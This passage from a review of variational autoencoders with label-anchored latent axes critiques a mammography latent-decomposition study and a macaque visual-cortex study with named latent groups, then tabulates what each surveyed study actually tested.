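Bertrand and Cardei (2026), in *Gradient-Based Latent Decomposition Reveals Mechanisms of Feature Degradation in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, asked where label information goes in a similar design. They trained a VAE with 256 latent axes on regions of breast X-rays, drawn from a set of 3,550. Two classifiers took the whole latent code as input, one to distinguish masses from calcium deposits and the other benign from malignant lesions. For each image, the researchers found the direction in the latent space that most strongly changed the first classifier's output.

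On average, only 4.4% of a code's length lay along this direction, no more than they would expect for a random direction among 256 axes. They then tested the classifiers on the part of the code along this direction and on the rest of the code. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier correctly ranks a random pair of examples, one from each class, so guessing would score 0.5.

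| Part of the code | Mass or calcium deposit | Benign or malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Whole code | 0.866 | 0.552 |
| Direction alone | 0.611 | 0.523 |
| Everything except the direction | 0.801 | 0.538 |

Removing the direction that affects the classifier most leaves nearly all of the information about lesion type in place. That direction would also be a weak measure of lesion type if someone gave it that name. It was not clearly better than random directions, which averaged 0.525 with a standard deviation of 0.089.

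Bertrand and Cardei argue that a simple label can shape only one narrow direction of the code and forces finer detail into the rest, but their evidence for this is weaker. The share of a code's length along a direction does not measure information, since a small shift along an axis can separate two classes perfectly if there is little noise. The direction can also differ from image to image, because the classifier is nonlinear. The model was also trained on malignancy labels, but its malignancy predictions were barely above chance, so the experiment gives little evidence of where that information was. The results show that labels alone do not concentrate a quantity in one place, but they do not show that anchoring would fail, since no loss term trained the model to put lesion type on one axis.

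### Named groups in recordings from the visual cortex

Some researchers name a group of axes instead of just one, which suits quantities that one number cannot describe. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex*, trained a VAE on electrical recordings from two macaques that were looking at 5,760 images of objects. The model had 24 axes in four groups of six. They trained one group with labels for the object's rotation in three dimensions, another with labels for its category, and the other two without labels.

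Adding labels only slightly reduced how much of the variation in the recordings the VAE reconstructed, from 76.9% to 76.6% for one animal and from 82.4% to 81.9% for the other.

The decoder of this VAE outputs brain activity rather than pictures, so Wang and colleagues used a separate image generator to see what each group represents. They shifted all six of a group's axes by the same amount, then used the generator to alter the original picture to match the shifted code. Shifting the rotation group rotated the object without changing its category, while shifting the category group could turn a face into a strawberry.

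How strongly this demonstrates control depends on the image generator. When the researchers instead trained an ordinary decoder to turn codes into pictures, shifting the rotation group still rotated the face a little, but shifting the category group did not change its category. They attribute this to the ordinary decoder averaging away differences, but the more powerful generator may also have produced some of the change itself. The shifts were also large, at 5 or 10 units on every axis, which is far outside the training data if each axis has a standard deviation near 1.

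The rotation group also had no consistent direction, since the same shift turned faces clockwise and cars anticlockwise. Wang and colleagues regard the group as consistently representing rotation, and suggest that the codes lie on a curved surface where different objects occupy different sides. But for someone who wants to read an angle from the code, a higher value means opposite directions for a face and a car, so "related to rotation" would be a more accurate name than "angle".

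The evidence for these effects is a set of example pictures, most of which start from a face, a car, a strawberry or a table. The researchers did not measure how much the objects rotated or how often something else changed.

### What each study tested

Few of these experiments combine scarce labels, unlabelled factors and a measured test of the decoder. Two smaller studies come closer, with different results. Fraser and Wielopolski's anchored red passed a removal test, though in a model without a KL penalty. In Gordon Rodríguez's face model, the decoder did not use the lighting axis until the model had fewer leftover axes.

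In the table below, "assumed" means that the researchers treat the claim as true, or that the name implies it, without a direct test.

| Data | Labels | Measurement | Control | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four image collections | 100 or 1,000 images, usually for every factor | tested, averaged over factors | assumed, with example pictures | tested for the encoder, averaged over factors |
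| Simulated flow | about 5 to 41 simulations, for both parameters | tested, averaged over two axes | assumed | tested for the encoder, with no leftover axes |
| Simulated galaxies | every image | tested | example pictures only | partly tested, with correlations and added noise |
| Simulated tables | the grouping of columns | tested, averaged over quantities | assumed | tested for the encoder; partly built into the decoder |
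| Satellite spectra | atmospheric estimates throughout training | tested for the whole code only | not claimed | not claimed |
| Mammograms | every image | tested for a direction found after training; weak | not claimed | tested; the rest of the code also predicts the label |
| Macaque recordings | rotation and category throughout training | assumed | example pictures from a separate generator | judged by eye |
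| Colours, without a KL penalty | about 83 labels | assumed | tested by removing red | tested by removing red |
| Face photographs | 15% of images | tested | tested; failed for lighting | assumed |
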